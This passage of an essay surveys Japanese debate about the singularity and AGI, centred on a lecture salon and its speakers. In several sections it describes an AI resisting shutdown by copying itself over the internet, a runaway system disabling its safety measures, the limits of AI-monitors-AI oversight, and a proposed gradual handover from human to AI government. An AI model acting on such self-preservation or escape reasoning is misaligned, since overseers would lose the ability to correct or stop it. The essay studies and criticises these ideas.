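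In the essay, Kurihara compared ambient computing to a stagehand who works unseen, and said that people would mistakenly believe their abilities had improved. He expected later systems to actually improve those abilities, by supporting creativity and perhaps eventually by merging people with machines. He also worried that a biased assistant might gradually change how someone creates without their noticing.

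### Treatment and enhancement

In the fifteenth lecture, Tatsuya Mima asked how far society should let people improve the brain directly. The summary in WirelessWire News mentions medical treatment, the state of enhancement technology and the resulting ethical problems, but not where he would set the limit.

Treatment deals with an illness or injury, while enhancement (エンハンスメント) raises an ability above the normal level. Junichi Ushiba of Keio University works on brain-machine interfaces, which read brain activity to control a device. Keio University's *The Future Opened by "Gentle BMI"* (2026) explains that he has developed the technology into a form of rehabilitation that draws on the brain's ability to reorganise itself. Helping a stroke patient to move again is clearly treatment, whereas using a similar device to help a healthy pianist learn faster would clearly be enhancement.

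Treatment and enhancement are harder to tell apart when two people both score 110 on an intelligence test whose average is 100, but one scored 130 before a stroke and the other has always scored 110. If the same brain stimulation raised both to 130, most people would call it treatment for the first and enhancement for the second, although the device, starting score and result are identical. Strictly, the definition counts both as enhancement because both people rise further above the normal level, so it misclassifies the stroke patient's case.

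Comparing people with their own past is one way to distinguish treatment from enhancement, but it makes restoring a healthy 70-year-old's memory to what it was at 30 a treatment, and ordinary ageing an illness. Engineers often avoid the problem by using a broader term, such as "augmentation". Hiroshima University's *人間拡張ってなに？* (2023) ("What Is Human Augmentation?"), a notice for a public talk by Yuichi Kurita, defines augmentation as making up for missing abilities and maintaining, strengthening and extending existing ones. This definition includes restoring the 70-year-old's memory, but it does not help anyone decide which interventions to permit.

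Safety is the most straightforward objection to enhancement. A paralysed patient may reasonably accept a risk that would be foolish for a student who wants better marks. Defenders of enhancement reply that adults already take risks for cosmetic surgery and mountaineering. That is a fair answer for adults who understand the risks, but not for children, so Matsuda's proposal to implant a "basic intelligence" in newborns would be especially hard to defend.

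Competition creates a different problem. If 1,000 applicants for 100 university places all use the same brain stimulator, 900 will still fail, and all 1,000 will have taken the risk of using it. Anyone who refuses may fall behind, so the choice is not entirely free. Subsidies would help poorer applicants keep up but would not create more places. But a surgeon who concentrates better helps patients as well as her own career. Society might therefore treat enhancement for public benefit more generously than enhancement for winning contests.

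Some critics also object that an enhanced achievement is not really the person's own, which is less convincing as a general rule because few people think coffee or glasses make an achievement false. Privacy seems a more serious concern, because a device that adjusts itself to the brain has to collect data from it. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's booklet on merging brains with AI, *BRAIN-AI × HITE*, describes the inside of the brain as the ultimate private information. Medical confidentiality gives patients some protection, but an employer who supplied such a device might want to see the data.

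The distinction between treatment and enhancement is probably more useful for deciding what public health insurance should pay for than for deciding what to ban. Safety, consent and pressure from others matter for both treatments and enhancements.

### Range of views

Saito approached the singularity from medicine and supercomputers, Takahashi from computational biology, Kurihara from AI and Mima from the ethics of changing the brain. Takahashi's and Kurihara's professional circles overlapped, since Kurihara was a visiting researcher at the laboratory Yamakawa headed.

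None of the four is known to have rejected the singularity. Takahashi called his August 2016 talk "Will the singularity really come?" and said that reaching it would require learning how living things process information, as well as better computers and software. But he wanted Japan to hurry and, like Saito, hoped that AI would speed up science. Kurihara described the AI of his day as an extension of the pocket calculator, yet in his 2017 slides for a government meeting, *AIネットワークの社会浸透に向けたシナリオ*, he marked the singularity on the path from tool-like to autonomous AI.

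Mima's question does not depend on belief in the singularity, since people could misuse a brain stimulator even if AI never surpassed them. A firmer sceptic may well have spoken at another Salon lecture.

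## The Salon in Japanese debate about AGI and its risks

Matsuda's Salon joined a debate already under way in Japan. The non-profit Japan Network Security Association had started a working group on the singularity in March 2014. Masayuki Hiroguchi (2015) of Ricoh Japan presented the group's ideas in *シンギュラリティの最新動向* ("Latest Trends in the Singularity"), which did not cover computer security. He expected brain-like computers to become a "new humanity" of silicon. He predicted that the technology would keep advancing despite some protests, and that silicon and carbon humans would live side by side while most industries declined. The group wanted a "soft landing" and planned to publish a report so that people could debate the social changes before they arrived.

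Matsuda had already contributed to this debate through the Information Processing Society of Japan's feature for computing professionals, "The Future of Humanity and ICT: 30 Years to the Singularity?" From February to June 2015, the communications ministry also ran a study group on the future of information technology as machines grew more intelligent. Hiroguchi listed both in his slides, along with a January 2015 series about the future on the public broadcaster NHK.

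The ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence was preparing a public statement. According to the minutes of its meeting on 9 February 2015, the committee wanted researchers and citizens to be aware of effects of AI that are hard to see. For example, society might come to value quick judgement over slow thought, which the members believed would directly affect human dignity. They thought the statement should probably address citizens, and they preferred a "Japanese" idea of living with machines to the view that technology decides everything.

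The committee disagreed about the singularity. Some members saw no prospect of a machine that could truly design itself, at least within ten years or so. Others replied that the threat was a superintelligence that nobody could understand or control, whether or not it could design itself. They all accepted that a singularity might happen within a hundred years. The minutes give only surnames, but the Matsuo and Kurihara who attended were probably Yutaka Matsuo and Satoshi Kurihara, the Salon's eleventh lecturer.

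These groups mostly discussed how Japan should prepare for a singularity, while Matsuda asked how the country could start one. His lectures were also more open. The committee planned to reach citizens with a statement, but anyone could attend the Salon, and Matsuda hoped that some of the audience would go on to help start a singularity.

### The Tokyo summit

Dentsu-ho reported that the Salon had inspired *WIRED*'s "Tokyo Singularity Summit" of 29 September 2015, which is the best evidence of the Salon's influence. The summit took place at Toranomon Hills in Tokyo with official support from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Tickets sold out quickly, and the organisers hastily added a second room. More than 600 people came, the largest crowd *WIRED*'s Japanese edition had ever had at an event.

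Dentsu-ho's *WIRED Hosts "Singularity Summit" to Explore AI and Humanity's Future* (2015) lists Matsuda among about a dozen speakers, along with Ben Goertzel, Motoaki Saito, an official from the economy ministry, and speakers from Microsoft Japan and the data-analysis company UBIC. Lav Varshney of the University of Illinois explained Chef Watson, a cooking app that used IBM's Watson. In the closing discussion, the guests reaffirmed their determination to build an AI equivalent to a whole human being, and to build it in Japan, which was very close to Matsuda's own aim.

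The Salon plausibly gave *WIRED* the idea, but the only evidence is a single clause in a report by Fumi Nitō, a Dentsu employee. Dentsu-ho's shorter news item about the summit names Matsuda but not the Salon. Nitō also hosted the 2017 discussion whose published version called Matsuda a central figure in Japan's singularity community, so the report and the discussion are not independent sources. Dentsu's two accounts of the summit also differ on what Saito said. According to Nitō's report, he spoke of fitting one human brain into 800 cubic centimetres. According to the news item, he spoke of fitting 7.3 billion brains into six litres, about a billion times as many per litre. He may have been describing two stages of his plan, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely too heavily on either account.

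The Salon was also only one possible source of the summit. Even if it prompted the event, the whole brain architecture study group supplied much of the content, and all three of the group's founders spoke there. The next day, Goertzel gave the keynote at SIG-AGI's founding symposium, and a new national AI research centre held its own founding symposium that afternoon.

### Falling behind

For Matsuda, the main danger was that Japan would miss the singularity and become a developing country. In University Journal, he estimated the ratio of spending on superintelligence by large American companies, Western governments and Japan at 1,000 to 100 to 1. The companies spent about 1 trillion yen a year, so Japan spent about 1 billion. He added that even the budget the education ministry had just requested would leave Japan behind by 100 to 1. He probably had that larger budget in mind when he told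 the summit that the ratio was 100 to 10 to 1.

The trouble with this view is that a country afraid of losing a race has less time for safety, and its hurry makes its rivals hurry too. Matsuda's answer was that the rivals would carry on anyway. In *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New Horizons in AI Alignment"), Yusuke Hayashi (2025) of the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese organisation, made an argument that could serve as a better answer. He argued that only companies and governments that aim to build AGI seriously consider alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He expected AGI to come from San Francisco or the region between Beijing and Shanghai, and wrote that Japan did not have the power to develop it. If he is right, a country that falls behind also loses much of its say over whether AGI is safe. It keeps some, because people can study alignment without building the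 most powerful systems, as Hayashi does.

### Safety by design

Yuuji Ichisugi wanted to build AGI, and in *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) he explained how he thought engineers and governments could make it safe. He expected an artificial brain to have roughly human powers of discovery and problem-solving, but its speed and memory would depend only on how much its owners spent. It would not age, and it could easily modify or copy itself. He considered these last features seriously dangerous.

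He proposed three safeguards:

- **Reward design.** Evolution gave animals desires that help them to reproduce, but engineers can choose a machine's desires. A robot should feel pleasure when it does its intended work well. It also needs to dislike hard knocks, or it will break, but designers should keep this dislike weak because it could grow into a drive for self-preservation.
- **Inherent safety.** In ordinary machinery, this means reducing the hazard itself, for example by limiting how much kinetic energy a machine has. Robots on the market should likewise have only as much strength, learning ability and reasoning ability as they need.
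- **Regulation.** Governments should treat highly intelligent robots as potential weapons and control who develops, makes and owns them.

In an August 2015 interview with Dentsu-ho, Hiroshi Yamakawa had described a serious difficulty for reward design, which he credited to the American AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An AI given the simple goal of winning at chess cannot keep improving if someone switches it off, so it may copy itself to other computers over the internet. It may also try to get more computing power. Keeping the self-preservation reward weak would not solve the problem, because the AI would try to survive in order to win, even though nobody had designed it to avoid damage.

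Ichisugi could reply that a robot with limited reasoning would never think of such a plan. This answer works well for a robot that carries boxes, but much less well for AGI, which is valuable because of its wide abilities. The most capable systems would then depend almost entirely on regulation. Ichisugi seems to have seen this difficulty. According to Dentsu-ho, he said in his talk at the summit that AI was only a tool for the time being and could not wipe out humanity, though people might misuse it for crime or war. But once AI surpassed humans, he said, a runaway system might disable all its safety measures.

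He also rejected the idea that AI could take humanity's place after our extinction. He argued that artificial beings lack the resilience of living things and would probably die out as well.

### Misplaced fear

In a 2021 essay for a communications ministry journal, whose title means roughly "What the AI Threat Really Is, and How People and AI Can Live Together", Satoshi Kurihara wrote that he thought much of the public's fear of AI came from films and from the way machines look. NHK's 2019 New Year's Eve song contest had featured a computer-generated version of the late singer Hibari Misora, which many viewers disliked. Kurihara blamed the almost-human image and thought viewers would not have objected to her recreated voice over old footage. He argued that people similarly see a robot vacuum cleaner or robot dog moving about, imagine that it has a mind, and then worry that it will hurt them.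 He also objected to the phrase "AI takes jobs", arguing that people take other people's jobs by using AI as a tool.

He did see dangers in AI, and warned about biased data, swarms of armed drones, and future autonomous systems that might rewrite their own goals. In slides from November 2020, he sorted weapons by how much they decide for themselves. He distinguished a "Roomba type", which follows its program right up to pulling the trigger, from a "Terminator type", which receives a goal and works out its own actions. He noted that an AI able to live with people would need the same level of autonomy as the Terminator type. That would include the considerate assistant in his Salon lecture.

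His reassurance about AI as a tool is much less convincing now that agents built on language models choose their own steps towards a goal someone gives them, which is a large part of what he meant by autonomy. Kurihara proposed using AI to monitor AI systems too complex for people to supervise. He called this realistic but admitted that it would leave people less and less room to step in.

It might work, but monitoring programs could also interact in unforeseen ways, like the trading programs in his warning about market crashes, and with weapons the result could be far worse.

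### Losing control

Yamakawa changed his mind about control between 2015 and 2024. In the 2015 interview he took the risk of runaway AI seriously, but thought people could reduce it enough by working out methods of control before AI overtook them. He hoped for a "soft" singularity, which people would notice only after it was over. He wanted advanced AI to pursue both everyone's happiness and humanity's survival, and to balance the two when they conflicted.

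By 2024 Yamakawa doubted that people could keep a superintelligence under control, and he regarded the loss of control as a threat to human survival. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-Brain-Like AI as a Bridge between Superintelligence and Humanity"), he argued that alignment research was limited because it treated superintelligence as a tool (Yamakawa, 2024). He proposed "mutual alignment", in which humans and superintelligences recognise each other's sovereignty and dignity and adjust to each other. His reasons were moral as well as practical, since he thought it would be discrimination to deny all rights to an AI that tries to survive and reacts to its situation with something like pain.

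Brain-like AGI could explain people to other AIs and those AIs to people, and argue for human welfare in a society of superintelligences. Researchers could match its computations to activity in a human brain to get some idea of whether it was in pain or felt empathy. Since the first AGI might not be brain-like, Yamakawa planned to publish a design that its builders could use to convert it. But they would need a strong reason to rebuild a machine that already worked, and brain-like AGI still does not exist.

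Yamakawa turned these ideas into a campaign in June 2025. Signatories of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025) agree that humanity's "most promising route to a sustainable future" is for humans and AIs to flourish together and protect each other. Yamakawa (2025) reports in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* that more than 170 people had signed by the time of a public discussion on 15 July. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes the plan he presented at that discussion. AIs would develop their own ethics under human guidance, and other AIs would act as an immune system against any that went rogue. A treaty would commit humans and AIs to defend each other. Human groups that the AIs trusted would help manage a gradual move from human to AI government. The manifesto's one-sentence statement does not mention this last step,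 so someone could easily sign it without wanting AI government.

When asked what humans could offer AIs, Yamakawa said that AIs could learn from the robustness that living societies had built up over a very long time. This is a weak reason for a superintelligence to keep its side of the bargain, because it could learn the lesson and then have no further use for humans. The panel also hoped for many AIs with different values, like the "eight million gods" of Shinto, so that no single AI could dominate. This is a better answer, but it requires that none of them pulls far ahead of the others. The panel acknowledged that people who expect a very rapid intelligence explosion find symbiosis unrealistic for this reason.

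Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher who has long worked on shogi, or Japanese chess, argued at the same event that AI could be a partner even if it remained a tool. When shogi programs began to rival human players, the programs' developers received threats. Now the programs are far stronger than any human, and the champion Sota Fujii trains with them on a computer he built himself. The example shows that people can still value human skill after machines surpass it. But it does little to address the problem of controlling AI, because nothing would lead a shogi program to resist its owner.

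Others share Yamakawa's idea of mutual adjustment. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) also proposes that people should change their values alongside AI. But it keeps "constraint mechanisms" among its principles for superintelligence, which seems wise while nobody knows whether one would reciprocate human trust.

### Risk in the Salon's own programme

Little of this debate appears in the Salon's known programme. Of the three lectures that WirelessWire News reported, Mima's dealt with ethics, but mainly the ethics of what people do to themselves. Kurihara's subject was the closest to alignment, because an assistant that acts without being asked has to work out what its user wants, but this is a very different problem from controlling a machine cleverer than its makers.

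Only three of the first fifteen Salon lectures are known. None of them was about alignment, though another speaker may have covered it. The *WIRED* summit included a talk on risk, Ichisugi's "Human-Like AI: Inherent Risks and Safety".

Takahashi, one of the Salon's speakers, later took up the subject. In *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) spoke for the AI Alignment Network at an open forum on AI governance and listed alignment first among his research interests. He spoke there eight years after his Salon lecture and was also working with Yamakawa's whole brain architecture organisation, so his interest in alignment may have had nothing to do with the Salon.

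### Matsuda and the Salon since 2025

The recent Japanese discussion of superintelligence has its own organisations. Yamakawa's campaign became the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026) on 1 January 2026, on the grounds that people can no longer rely on using and controlling AI as a tool. Participants in the July 2025 dialogue traced Japan's openness to living with AI to *Astro Boy*, and the published report has no reference to Matsuda or the Salon. Tohoku University's notice for Matsuda's October 2025 lecture gives his affiliation as Kobe University and also omits the Salon.
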